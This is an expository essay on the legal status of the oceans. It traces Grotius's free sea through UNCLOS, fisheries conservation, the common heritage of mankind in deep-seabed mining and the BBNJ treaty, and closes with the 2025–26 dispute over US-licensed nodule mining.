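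Other scholars have been more critical. Alberto Miele, whose 1998 article De Lucia summarises, objects to Grotius's use of the category of things common to all, and to his ambiguous use of *ius gentium*, the "law of nations". For the Romans this phrase usually meant rules that all peoples happened to share, such as those on buying and selling. Grotius needed rules that bound nations in their dealings with each other, and the phrase covered both. He separated the two meanings in his reply to Welwod, but few people could have known this because the reply was not published until the nineteenth century.

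Grotius's sources gave the sea three different labels: nobody's, common to all, and public. *Mare Liberum* accepts that the sea is "no man's", but distinguishes it from fish and birds, which are also nobody's but which anyone may make his own. On this view, nobody owns the sea and everyone may use it. The position is coherent, but in his later reply Grotius often writes only that the sea "belongs to no one", which sounds as if the first person to take it could own it.

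Some of this blurring predates Grotius. *L'acqua da bene economico a «res communis omnium» a bene collettivo* finds that the Roman sources, when explaining why nobody may keep others from the sea, sometimes class it as nobody's and sometimes as public. Miele also accepts that Grotius was arguing about a dispute of his own time, not writing a history of Roman law.

### How much of the sea is still common?

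The modern rule is close to Grotius's. Article 87 of UNCLOS opens the high seas to all states, including those without a coast. States may sail, fish, fly over the water, lay cables and pipelines, build artificial islands and do research there. Under Article 89, no state may validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. In Hohfeld's terms, states have liberties to use the high seas under Article 87 but, because of Article 89, no power to acquire sovereignty over them.

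The high seas have shrunk since 1945. As De Lucia notes, UNCLOS defines them as whatever lies outside the zones of coastal states, and those zones have grown enormously.

In September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the natural resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. In a second proclamation he announced conservation zones for fisheries off the American coast. Truman said the waters would remain high seas, open to ships. Other governments went further, and in 1947 Chile and Peru each claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which states adopted in 1982, allows every coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to that width.

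| Distance from the coast | Who has sovereignty over the water? | Who may fish? | May foreign ships sail through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles (territorial sea) | The coastal state | Those whom the coastal state permits | Yes, if their passage is innocent |
| From 12 to 200 nautical miles (exclusive economic zone) | No state | Those whom the coastal state permits | Yes |
| Beyond 200 nautical miles (high seas) | No state | Everyone, subject to treaties and conservation duties | Yes |

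Exclusive economic zones cover more than a third of the sea's surface, including most of the best fishing grounds. They can extend 200 miles from the coast, the distance Grotius had mockingly suggested for such claims. A coastal state can keep foreign boats from fishing 150 miles out, but it can't stop a cargo ship from passing. The zones therefore restrict the use that fits badly with Grotius's premise that one person's use of the sea leaves enough for others, since fishing can deplete stocks.

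Enclosure gives one government the power to limit the catch, though it may not use that power well. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977, which gave it control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland. The cod stock collapsed anyway, and Canada had to close the fishery in 1992.

### The fur seals of the Pribilof Islands

In the 1880s the United States tried another way of limiting the catch, by claiming to own the animals. Fur seals came ashore every year on the Bering Sea's Pribilof Islands, which the United States had bought from Russia in 1867 with the rest of Alaska. Hunters, many from Canada, killed the seals in open water. American government ships began seizing British vessels there, about 60 miles from land according to Quimbee's case summary, *Bering Sea Fur Seals Arbitration (Great Britain v. United States)*. Britain protested, and in 1892 the two governments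 agreed to let seven arbitrators decide.

The United States relied partly on Russia's old rights. In 1821 Russia had claimed jurisdiction for 100 Italian miles from its coasts in the Bering Sea. But in the *Award between the United States and the United Kingdom*, reprinted in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, the arbitrators found that Russia had soon reduced this claim to the range of a cannon shot. The United States had acquired all of Russia's rights, but these included no exclusive rights beyond territorial waters.

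The United States also claimed the seals themselves. Harlan, a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court and one of the two American arbitrators, describes two versions of this claim in *Opinions of Mr Justice Harlan at the Conference in Paris*. The United States argued that it owned either the herd or the sealing industry on the islands, and that in either case it could protect the seals from hunters at sea.

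The claim to the seal herd resembled a Roman keeper's claim to his pigeons while they were away, because the seals returned just as reliably. But nobody had tamed the seals, and they would have returned to the islands no matter who governed there.

On 15 August 1893 five of the seven arbitrators, all except the two Americans, decided that the United States had no right of property in the seals, and no right to protect them, more than three miles from shore. The award gives no reasons, but it meant that a fur seal on the high seas was a *res nullius*, which the British crews had been free to take.

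That would have left the seals with no protection at sea. But the 1892 treaty had told the arbitrators what to do if the United States lost, which was to work out the rules that the two countries needed in order to preserve the seals. They wrote nine articles, and these read much like a modern fisheries agreement:

- Nobody from either country could hunt seals within 60 miles of the Pribilofs at any time of year.
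- From 1 May to 31 July they could not hunt on the high seas anywhere in a much larger area, which took in the eastern Bering Sea and the north-eastern Pacific down to the 35th parallel.
- Only sailing vessels with a special licence could take part, and their captains had to record the place and date of each hunt and the number and sex of the seals.
- Nets, explosives and most firearms were illegal.

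Indigenous people on the Pacific coast could keep hunting from their own canoes outside the Bering Sea, as long as they were not working for someone else. The two governments were to review the rules every five years.

The United States lost its claim to own the seals but got a closed zone twenty times as wide as its territorial waters. The arbitrators could order this only because both governments had agreed in advance to let them, and the rules bound only American and British citizens. Crews from other countries could still hunt inside the 60-mile zone. The problem eased in 1911, when Japan and Russia joined Britain and the United States in banning seal hunting at sea, and the countries where the seals bred agreed to share the skins they took on land.

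### Who limits the catch?

The seals needed a treaty because the sea's common status did not protect them. Under that status, no one may claim the sea or keep others out of it, but a crew can kill the last seal or net the last shoal without doing either.

Each crew also has a reason to take too much. Suppose ten crews fish a stock that can replace 100 tonnes a year, and they already catch 100 tonnes. A crew that catches one more tonne receives the full price for it, but all ten share the loss from a smaller stock next year, so that crew bears only about a tenth of it. All ten can reason this way, so the stock can shrink without any crew breaking the law. Ku observes that international law long concentrated on sharing resources successfully, and turned to conservation only when there might soon be nothing left to share.

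A defender of the common sea can reply that this was the law in 1609 but that the law has since changed. Article 87 requires states to use their freedoms with "due regard" for the interests of other states. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Britain and Iceland over cod, that states could no longer fish the high seas without considering conservation and one another's rights. Under a 1995 agreement on fish that migrate or cross the 200-mile line, only states that join the regional body managing a stock, or agree to apply its rules, may fish for it.

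Grotius accepted that people could agree to limit their fishing. He quoted Ulpian on a man who owned two estates by the sea and wanted to sell one on condition that the buyer did not fish in a certain place. The seller could not burden the sea itself, because it is open to everyone by nature, but he could bind the buyer by contract. Fisheries treaties likewise bind the states that sign them without changing the legal status of the sea.

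The reply is good but incomplete. Ulpian's contract would not have stopped a stranger from fishing in the same place, and the 1995 agreement does not bind states that have not joined it. A shipowner who dislikes the quotas can register a boat in one of those states. That state still has a general duty under UNCLOS to cooperate in conserving the fish, but the duty does not set a specific catch limit.

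## What does the common heritage of mankind add?

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to a UN committee about the ocean floor for a whole morning. Malta had been independent for only three years, and a member of the US Congress had publicly asked whether it was acting as a sounding board for the British. Pardo replied that nobody had prompted his government to raise the subject.

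Pardo was worried about mining and weapons on the seabed. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he cited an estimate that nodules on the floor of the Pacific held 7.9 billion tons of copper. That would last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, against 40 years for the known reserves on land. A ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to raise and process, and the metal in it would sell for $40 to $100. He also thought that navies would put tracking devices and nuclear weapons on the seabed. He predicted a "competitive scramble" for sovereign rights there, larger than the nineteenth-century scramble for Asia and Africa.

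He wrongly expected large-scale mining to be possible within about a decade. The first commercial mine was still only planned when *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (Mirasola, 2024) discussed it. But his legal argument did not depend on the timing.

### Why neither older category would do

Pardo pointed out that the seabed is land, and that states can acquire unclaimed land by occupying it. Courts had also required very little control over remote territory, as in the *Eastern Greenland* case. If the seabed was *terra nullius*, a country with the right machines might acquire much of it by building a few installations.

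The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf made this easier by giving each coastal state rights over the neighbouring seabed without requiring it to occupy anything. These rights extended to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to wherever the depth allowed exploitation, so the boundary moved outwards whenever the technology improved. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda concluded that the whole ocean floor was already somebody's continental shelf. Pardo noted that, on that reading, the owners of small islands such as Clipperton would control vast areas of seabed.

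Treating the seabed as a *res communis*, like the water above it, would have prevented these claims but left the nodules to whoever could reach them. The American lawyer Northcutt Ely suggested a similar arrangement, in which each mining vessel would be governed only by the country whose flag it flew until there was enough competition to justify an international licensing system. Pardo objected that two crews might go after the same deposit, and that machines might one day stay on the bottom with no vessel above them. He also expected cheap metal from the sea to hurt countries that depended on exporting metal from the land.

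The few countries with deep-sea technology would therefore benefit under either category. They would get the seabed itself if it was a *res nullius* and only the nodules if it was a *res communis*, and nobody else would have a share or a legal complaint in either case.

The Wealth of the Commons' *The Common Heritage of Mankind* traces Pardo's idea to a draft World Constitution of 1948, which would have made the earth and its resources the common property of mankind. In July 1967, a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges had already called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind". Pardo added a plan for an international agency to run the seabed and, as Mirasola describes, a proposal to spend mining income on helping poor countries.

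### The declaration of 1970

Three years later the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970), based on Pardo's proposals, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were the common heritage of mankind. No state or person could appropriate the area, it had to be used peacefully, and mining had to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries.

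States agreed on less than the vote suggests. The declaration left the area's boundary to be decided later, so a state could vote for the principle without knowing how much seabed it was giving up. States also disagreed about its legal force. According to Mirasola, industrial countries mostly regarded it as a vague statement of policy, while developing countries argued that it stated a new rule of law.

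The principle became part of a treaty in 1982, when states adopted UNCLOS. Article 136, a single sentence, makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The articles after it, in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, set out what this means. According to *Framework under international law*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), writers usually find five elements in the principle. The table lists them and compares each with the law of the high seas.

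| Element | Article of UNCLOS | Rule for the Area | Is there a similar rule for the high seas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appropriation | 137 | No state may claim any part, and nobody may acquire minerals except under the treaty | Only in part: no state may claim the water, but a fisher owns the catch |
| Shared management | 137 and 153 | The International Seabed Authority organises and controls all mining | No |
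| Shared benefits | 140 | Mining must benefit mankind as a whole, and the Authority must share the proceeds fairly | No |
| Peaceful use | 141 | All states may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes | Yes, in Article 88 |
| Care for later generations | 145 | The Authority must make rules to prevent pollution and protect plants and animals | Only in part: states have a general duty to protect the sea |

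Most of what common heritage adds to the older idea of a common sea is therefore in the second and third rows. Peaceful use adds almost nothing. Care for later generations is the hardest element to find in the treaty, because Part XI, the part on the Area, never mentions them. It protects the marine environment, which will help people in the future, but it does not require anyone to leave them any nodules. Pardo may not have seen a need for that, since he believed that new nodules were forming faster than the world was using several of the metals in them. But a nodule takes millions of years to grow, so a mined field is effectively gone.

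Mirasola thinks that states have agreed on only three things: no sovereignty, peaceful use, and some benefit for humanity, however small. This shorter list is a better guide to what governments accept as a general principle. But it is too short to describe UNCLOS, because it omits the managing body, which is the clearest difference between how the convention treats nodules and how it treats fish.

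### Does mankind own the nodules?

Under Article 137(2), all rights in the Area's resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". This sounds like ownership, which several people had proposed. In 1967 the American senator Frank Church suggested giving the United Nations title to the minerals, and the lawyers' conference that year wanted the deep seabed to "appertain to the United Nations". During the UNCLOS negotiations, China's delegate told a United Nations committee that the resources were the common property of the people of the whole world.

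Pardo was less sure. *The Common Heritage* (Pardo, 1975) collects his speeches up to 1974, with an introduction by Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a writer and campaigner on ocean law. In 1968 he said that the principle could logically extend to "property that cannot be divided without the consent of all", which is very close to Pufendorf's positive community. By 1970 he was avoiding the word "property", because Roman ownership had included a right to misuse things, and said that common heritage meant "the absence of property". People could use the heritage but not own it, and they had a duty to pass it on. The agency he proposed would have been "a trustee for all countries", not a sovereign.

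In Hohfeld's terms, mankind has a claim-right that nobody mine without permission, which the Authority enforces, and a right to share in the proceeds. It has no power to sell the nodules while they lie on the seabed. That alone would not stop mankind from being an owner, just as it should not have stopped the Yolngu, whose law did not let them transfer their land. A bigger difficulty is that owners normally decide what happens to their property, and mankind has no way to decide. Governments decide for it, and only those that have joined the treaty have a vote.

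Mirasola prefers to compare the common heritage with a public trust. In American law, a state government holds certain waters and shores for the public and may not simply give them away. In 1892 the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not hand over part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway company. A trust needs property, a trustee, a beneficiary and a way for the beneficiary to hold the trustee to its duties.

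The Area has the first two. Its beneficiary is vague, because "mankind" could mean states, everyone now alive, or future generations as well. Enforcement is also incomplete. A state that has joined the treaty can take the Authority to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and so can a mining contractor in some disputes, but an islander who thinks the Authority is wasting the heritage cannot. Under Roman law, by contrast, a person whose neighbour had blocked the shore could ask the praetor for an order himself.

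"Beneficiary" still seems the best of the three answers because it fits the words "on whose behalf" and explains why the Authority can control the nodules without owning them. It also makes the lack of a remedy look like a defect in the trust, whereas there would be nothing to enforce if nobody held any property in the Area.

### From prospecting to a contract

Prospecting for minerals in the Area gives nobody a right to them. Under Annex III of UNCLOS, a prospector must notify the Authority and accept its rules, but others may search the same place at the same time. The prospector may keep only a reasonable quantity of minerals for testing. A company that discovers the richest nodule field in the Pacific therefore gains only the knowledge of where it is, whereas Hadrian's rule gave someone who found treasure by chance at least half of it.

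To go further, the company needs a contract. Article 153 allows mining by the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority. It also allows mining by states that have joined the treaty, their state companies, and private firms that such a state sponsors. A firm normally gets its sponsorship from its state of nationality, but if another state or its citizens control the firm, that state may have to sponsor it too.

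The sponsor has to make sure that the firm obeys the treaty. If the firm breaks the rules and causes damage, the sponsor may be liable, unless the sponsor took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the firm comply. The firm then submits a plan of work. A commission of experts reviews the plan, and the Authority's Council, which has 36 member states, decides whether to approve it. An approved plan becomes a contract that gives the firm an exclusive right to explore its site and, with further approval, to mine there later.

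### One applicant, two sites

An applicant for a nodule contract has to offer the Authority enough seabed for two mines. It divides this into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its data on both. The Authority then chooses one part, called a reserved area, to keep for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant gets the other. The International Seabed Authority's detailed rules on exploring for nodules are in its *Law of the Sea* (2001).

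Suppose a company has surveyed 270,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The northern part has 10 kilograms of nodules per square metre and the southern part has 8. If the metal content of the nodules is the same everywhere, the company can make the two parts equal by drawing the line so that the north covers 120,000 square kilometres and the south 150,000. Each part then holds 1.2 billion tonnes of nodules.

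If the Authority keeps the north, the company gets the southern 150,000 square kilometres, which is the most that one nodule exploration contract may cover. It normally has to give back half of that in stages over eight years, so that it cannot sit on a huge site that it does not need. The 270,000 square kilometres would end up like this:

| Who has it after eight years | Square kilometres |
|---|---|
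| The company | 75,000 |
| The Enterprise or a developing country (reserved area) | 120,000 |
| Nobody, until someone else applies | 75,000 |

The rule works like sharing a cake between two children, where one cuts and the other chooses. If the company drew the line so that the north held 1.5 billion tonnes and the south 0.9 billion, it would probably be left with the south. But the rule protects the Authority only if the Authority can tell which part is better, and it has to rely largely on data that the company collected.

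The reserved areas are the most original part of the system because they give poorer countries a surveyed site without the cost of finding it, but they don't provide the money to mine it. In 2011 the small Pacific state of Nauru sponsored a company that won a contract for a reserved area, and the company later became a subsidiary of a Canadian firm. If a mine ever opens there, Nauru should earn something from it, but the investors who paid for the ships will expect much of the profit.

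### What did the industrial countries get removed?

The United States accepted some kind of common heritage under President Nixon, who was willing to share part of the profits with developing countries. President Reagan's government thought the final text favoured those countries too much and gave the Authority too much power over miners. In 1982 the United States and three other states voted against UNCLOS, while 17, including Britain and West Germany, abstained.

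This meant the Authority risked having to manage deep-sea mining without the countries most able to do it or pay for it. Talks began again in 1990, after communism collapsed in eastern Europe and enthusiasm for planned economies faded almost everywhere. They led to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994). Despite its title, the agreement rewrote much of Part XI, and it prevails wherever the two conflict.

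| Subject | Original Part XI | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to make theirs available to the Enterprise | No such duty |
| Output | A formula limited production, to protect mines on land | No limit of this kind |
| The Enterprise | States had to help finance its first mine | It gets no compulsory funding and must work on commercial principles, starting with joint ventures |
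| Payments | A fixed fee of $1 million a year, with detailed financial terms | Fair rates, comparable with those for mining on land |
| Reserved areas | The applicant had no special claim to the site it gave up | The applicant has first refusal on a joint venture there with the Enterprise |
| Voting | Industrial states feared that others would outvote them | They can block decisions on how to distribute money |
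| Later changes | A review conference could eventually impose new rules on states that disagreed | No such conference |

The Agreement achieved its purpose, because most industrial countries then joined UNCLOS. The United States did not join, and it has since moved to license seabed miners itself.

### Did the 1994 Agreement empty the idea?

Mirasola argues that the changes "eviscerated" the aim of redistributing wealth to poorer countries. This is largely right about the mechanisms for redistribution. The Enterprise was supposed to let countries without technology mine for themselves. Without compulsory funding or technology transfer, it can do so only if a commercial partner wants to work with it. A right to share the proceeds is also weaker if the states that would pay can block the decision to share them.

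Defenders of the Agreement can reply that it did not change Article 137. A company still can't acquire any part of the Area by occupying it, or gain good title to a nodule just by picking it up. Article 140, on sharing the benefits, also remains in force, and in Article 311 the parties agreed never to amend the basic principle in Article 136.

If the common heritage regime had kept only its ban on claiming territory, the seabed would have differed little from the high seas. But it also kept the requirement that miners have a contract, which gives the Authority bargaining power when it sets the price of mining. How much mankind receives will depend on the rates it charges, which nobody had to pay while there were no commercial mines.

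Even generous rates might not raise much money. A mine that sold metal worth $2 billion a year and paid 5 per cent of that to the Authority would contribute $100 million a year, or slightly more than one cent for each person on earth. That could matter to a few poor countries or to a fund with a definite purpose, but it would be too little to matter if divided among everyone.

Pardo thought coastal states were a greater danger to the common heritage. Mann Borgese explains that Pardo wanted national control to end at a depth of 200 metres or 12 miles from the coast, because most of the known wealth of the seabed lay close to land. He warned that an authority without valuable seabed would be meaningless. UNCLOS instead gave coastal states the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and in some places to 350 or more. That took most of the offshore oil and gas out of the common heritage in 1982, when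 developing countries with long coastlines wanted wide zones as much as anyone. The critics are right that little was left to redistribute, but they blame the 1994 agreement too much for this.

### The nodule and the microbe living on it

Pardo had wanted to manage the whole ocean as a unit, from the surface to the floor. He limited his 1967 proposal to the seabed because, according to Mann Borgese, the great powers would have kept a broader one off the agenda. By 1971 he was calling for a single authority over all the sea beyond national limits, including its living resources.

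UNCLOS took the narrower course. Article 133 defines "resources", for the purposes of Part XI, as minerals. A nodule is therefore part of the common heritage, but the treaty does not clearly give the same status to a microbe living on it. This difference mattered little in 1982 but matters more now that companies use genes from deep-sea organisms to develop drugs and industrial enzymes, because a laboratory that has sequenced a gene can often copy it without collecting another sample.

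When states began negotiating a treaty about life in the high seas and the Area, many developing countries argued that the genetic resources there were common heritage too. Several industrial countries replied that collecting them was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. States adopted the treaty in June 2023, and it took effect in January 2026. It is usually called the High Seas Treaty or the BBNJ Agreement, where BBNJ stands for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction".

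The treaty includes both positions. Article 7 lists among its guiding principles the common heritage of humankind, the freedom of scientific research and the other freedoms of the high seas. No state may claim sovereignty over the genetic resources, and activities involving them must benefit all humanity. But a scientist can collect a sponge without the kind of contract that a miner needs from an international authority to lift a nodule. The scientist's government only has to make sure that the expedition is reported to a public register, which the treaty calls a clearing-house, normally six months ahead, and that details of where to find the samples and data are added later.

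The treaty also shares benefits differently. At first, it makes developed countries pay into a fund each year instead of charging whoever profits from a particular organism. Each country pays half of what it contributes to the treaty's budget, on top of that contribution. The parties may later replace this with payments closer to a royalty, such as a percentage of sales, but they left the choice and the rates to future meetings.

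They also left open whether the organisms themselves are common heritage. Article 7 refers to the principle as UNCLOS sets it out, and governments that opposed the extension can point out that UNCLOS applied it only to the Area and its minerals. Governments that supported it can point to the duty to benefit all humanity and the ban on sovereign claims. The opponents' reading fits the words of Article 7 better, but the supporters' reading fits more of the treaty as a whole.

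The rules on genetic resources do not cover ordinary fishing, so a fish that a crew catches for food still belongs to the crew. The rules can apply if a laboratory studies the genes of the same fish to develop a drug, but they do not forbid patents. A company that patents an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe can keep the income until the parties agree on a royalty. Its government must try to ensure that the public register shows where to find the patent.

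## Does common heritage bind those who never agreed to it?

States that joined UNCLOS accepted that nobody may mine the Area without a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The United States never joined, and it has had its own law for licensing seabed miners since 1980. In late 2026 a company was waiting for an American permit to mine part of the Pacific floor. Whether such mining would be lawful depends on whether a rule that began in a treaty can bind a country outside it.

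### Nodules as fish

The US Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* while states were still negotiating UNCLOS. The Act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like sailing or fishing. In it, the United States also disclaims sovereignty over any part of the deep seabed and ownership of its resources. According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS*, Congress accepted that miners must show reasonable regard for the interests of other states.

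The *Restatement* of American foreign relations law, an influential summary that UNCLOS Debate quotes, compares the minerals to fish in the high seas, which are "open to anyone to take". On this view the seabed is a *res communis* and each nodule on it is a *res nullius*.

The details of the Act fit the comparison quite well. A commercial recovery permit recognises the holder's right "to own, transport, use, and sell" what it recovers. But the US Congress made the permit exclusive only against American citizens and companies from "reciprocating states", whose licences the United States recognises in return, so the United States does not claim to keep a Chinese company off the site. American citizens are less free than the comparison suggests, because they may mine only with a licence or permit from their own government or a reciprocating state, or under a treaty that binds the United States.

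### Can the rule have become custom?

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. People who think American mining would be illegal therefore rely mostly on customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule exists only if states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it.

In *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*, the law-of-the-sea scholar Ekaterina Antsygina writes that the ban on appropriating the Area could pass this test. Most states belong to the Authority, and many have passed laws that let their companies work in the Area only with the Authority's involvement. In response to the American plans, 39 member states and the African Group, which represents 49 countries, reaffirmed that the Authority is the only internationally recognised body with jurisdiction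 over the Area. The UN's 1970 declaration on the seabed is weaker evidence, because governments disagreed from the start about whether it was law.

Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova, in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, reply that members of the Authority would behave this way anyway, because the treaty obliges them to. Only the conduct of non-members could show that a rule separate from the treaty exists, and there is little evidence that non-members accept one. Eastwood has a stake in the question, since the order in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) names him as the agent of a mining company that is suing the Authority.

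The objection is serious, but it goes too far if it means that a treaty's parties can never supply evidence of custom. The more states joined a treaty, the harder it would be to show that its rules were customary. The United States itself relies on UNCLOS's navigation rules as custom while staying outside the treaty. Eastwood and his co-authors could answer that ships had sailed under many of those rules long before 1982, whereas Article 137 was a new rule that states had only just negotiated.

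### What counts as appropriation?

Article 137 combines several rules, and some may have become customary law without the others. The United States accepts in its own statute that it cannot claim sovereignty over the seabed. The disagreement is about whether a company that lifts nodules under an American permit "appropriates" part of the Area.

Antsygina describes how scholars disagree. James Kraska and his co-author Rewatkar argue that the 1980 Act avoids appropriation because it claims no ownership of, or exclusive rights over, any seabed areas or resources. Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German international lawyer, holds that common heritage, to the extent that it is customary law, does not forbid states from mining on their own. André Nollkaemper and Joanna Dingwall read the ban on appropriation much more broadly, as covering all exploration and mining outside the Authority's system.

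Kraska and Rewatkar's argument is stronger for the seabed than for the nodules. A permit that lets a company own and sell nodules lets it appropriate them in the ordinary sense. The United States answers that a fisher who keeps a fish has not claimed the sea. But a mined nodule field, unlike a fish stock, does not recover, so a company that strips a site has taken nearly everything of value there.

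*Three Legal Constraints on U.S. Unilateral Deep-Sea Mining* (Antsygina, 2026) questions whether shared management, the element of common heritage that requires miners to go through the Authority, binds states that never agreed to it. The post relies instead on the duties to cooperate and to show due regard for other states, and on the Authority's "objective international personality", which means that even non-members must accept that it exists as a legal body.

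It seems most likely that the ban on claiming seabed territory binds every state, but that the duty to get a contract from the Authority does not yet bind states that never agreed to it. American miners would then be free to take nodules, provided they did not interfere unreasonably with anyone else's work.

### A state that kept objecting

Even if all of Article 137 had become customary law, the United States could claim to be a persistent objector. A state that objects to a customary rule while it is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it.

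Eastwood and colleagues point to the 1980 Act and note that the American government has maintained and updated the rules under it. At a meeting of the UNCLOS parties in June 2025, the United States repeated that the convention's seabed regime did not bind it and was not customary international law. It had voted against the whole convention in 1982.

This record has weaknesses. President Nixon had been willing to share some of the profits of mining, and Congress meant the 1980 Act as an interim measure until an international system existed. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a post on a Norwegian law-of-the-sea blog, says that states had seemingly abandoned the possibility of unilateral mining in the 1990s. But a government can keep a legal position without acting on it, and none of this amounts to the United States accepting that American companies needed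 the Authority's permission.

Some delegations to the Authority have suggested that common heritage may be a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule so fundamental that no state can exempt itself by objecting. The prohibitions of genocide and slavery are standard examples. The requirement to hold a mining contract is hard to place in that class, since states rewrote much of the contract system in 1994 to attract industrial countries.

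### Who would own the nodules?

If the United States is right about all this, its miners have no duty to leave the nodules alone, but other countries might not have to treat the nodules as the miners' property.

Under Article 137(3), nobody may acquire rights in minerals from the Area except in accordance with Part XI, and no such rights "shall be recognized" otherwise. Eastwood and colleagues accept that the parties promised one another this, but argue that the article does not cancel a miner's title in every legal system. Courts ordinarily decide who owns movable goods under domestic law, and use conflict-of-laws rules to choose which country's law applies. A court could therefore choose American law and find that the permit holder owns the nodules.

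They also argue that the duty of non-recognition arises only when somebody has acted unlawfully, and that an American with an American permit has broken no international law. This argument is weak because Article 137(3) bars recognition of rights to minerals acquired outside Part XI, whether or not Part XI bound the person who acquired them. The argument about domestic law is better, but mainly for countries outside the treaty. A government that promised not to recognise a title can hardly keep that promise if its courts apply the American law that created the title.

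| Where the question arises | Would the permit holder's title count? |
|---|---|
| In the United States | Yes, under the 1980 Act |
| In another country outside UNCLOS | Possibly. Its own law decides, and the treaty does not require it to refuse |
| In a country that has joined UNCLOS | Its government has promised not to recognise the title, though its courts may need legislation before they can refuse |

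It is unclear who would own the nodules if a court refused to recognise the miner's title. If somebody stole some from a warehouse in a treaty country, the court would not want to leave them with the thief. It might protect the miner's possession without deciding that the miner owned them, much as the praetor protected a Roman who had built on the beach.

Non-recognition could matter most to businesses that deal with the miner. Antsygina asks whether treaty parties would have to stop their insurers, refiners, commodity traders and ports from helping the miner, and thinks a strong duty to do so could make American-licensed mining unprofitable. Eastwood and colleagues reply that Article 137(3) covers rights in the minerals, not finance, services or purchase contracts. That distinction is easy to apply to a bank or a caterer but much harder to apply to a refinery that buys nodules, because the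 refinery is paying for title to them.

The Authority's secretary-general has proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion on whether non-appropriation has become customary law and what the treaty's parties must refuse to recognise. The proposal does not cover whether American permits are lawful, so the Chamber would not be asked to judge a state that is not a party to the treaty.

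### One company under two systems

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, wants to mine nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of 4.5 million square kilometres in the Pacific. It owns Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which won a contract under Nauru's sponsorship in 2011, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. Both have contracts with the Authority to explore, but not to mine.

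In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek an American permit. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that such unilateral action violated international law. In April President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14285. The order directed federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including beyond national jurisdiction, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The company's American subsidiary then applied to NOAA, the government's ocean agency, for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit.

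Antsygina writes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas in those applications overlap substantially with those that NORI and TOML hold from the Authority. The overlap helps the group because an American permit would keep American rivals off the site and the Authority's contracts keep out companies that work under the treaty. As long as its sister companies hold those contracts, the American subsidiary is also less likely to face a foreign contractor who can complain that it ignored their interests.

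Canada may have a duty to intervene because it is a party to UNCLOS. Article 139 requires parties to ensure that a company follows Part XI if they or their nationals "effectively" control it. Coalter Lathrop, whose argument Antsygina discusses, thinks this could oblige Canada to act against the American subsidiary even though Canada does not sponsor it. Eastwood and colleagues think the article covers only sponsors. They note that the Authority, in earlier advisory proceedings, described the duty as supervising sponsored contractors.

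The wording supports Lathrop's reading, since it does not mention sponsorship, but the surrounding rules support his opponents' because they give a state no procedure for supervising a company it does not sponsor. Antsygina adds that many legal systems treat a subsidiary as separate from its parent and would need new laws to regulate a foreign one. Even on Lathrop's reading, Canada would only have to take reasonable steps, not guarantee the result.

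### What did the Chamber decide?

In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked for more information from contractors who might be breaking their contracts. NORI replied that the request was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance, and gave it until 31 May to answer questions. Antsygina reports that the questions included whether NORI had directly or indirectly helped anyone to appropriate the Area outside the treaty, and whether it had shared its contract data.

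NORI and TOML sued the Authority on 5 June, in the first contentious cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber. They said the Authority had singled them out without warning or a proper explanation. NORI's 15-year contract was also about to expire, and the company feared the inquiry would harm its application for an extension.

The Chamber gave its orders on 18 July, and ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the one for NORI. The company had asked the judges to suspend the inquiry, block any findings from it, and stop it from affecting the extension. They granted none of these requests, but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension procedure, and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. Both sides had to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse.

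The Authority argued that Article 189 prevents the Chamber from reviewing its discretionary decisions. The judges answered that the duty to follow fair procedure is separate from that discretion, so the Chamber could protect fair procedure without making the Authority's decisions for it. This view was provisional, and the Chamber could still change it when it hears the full case.

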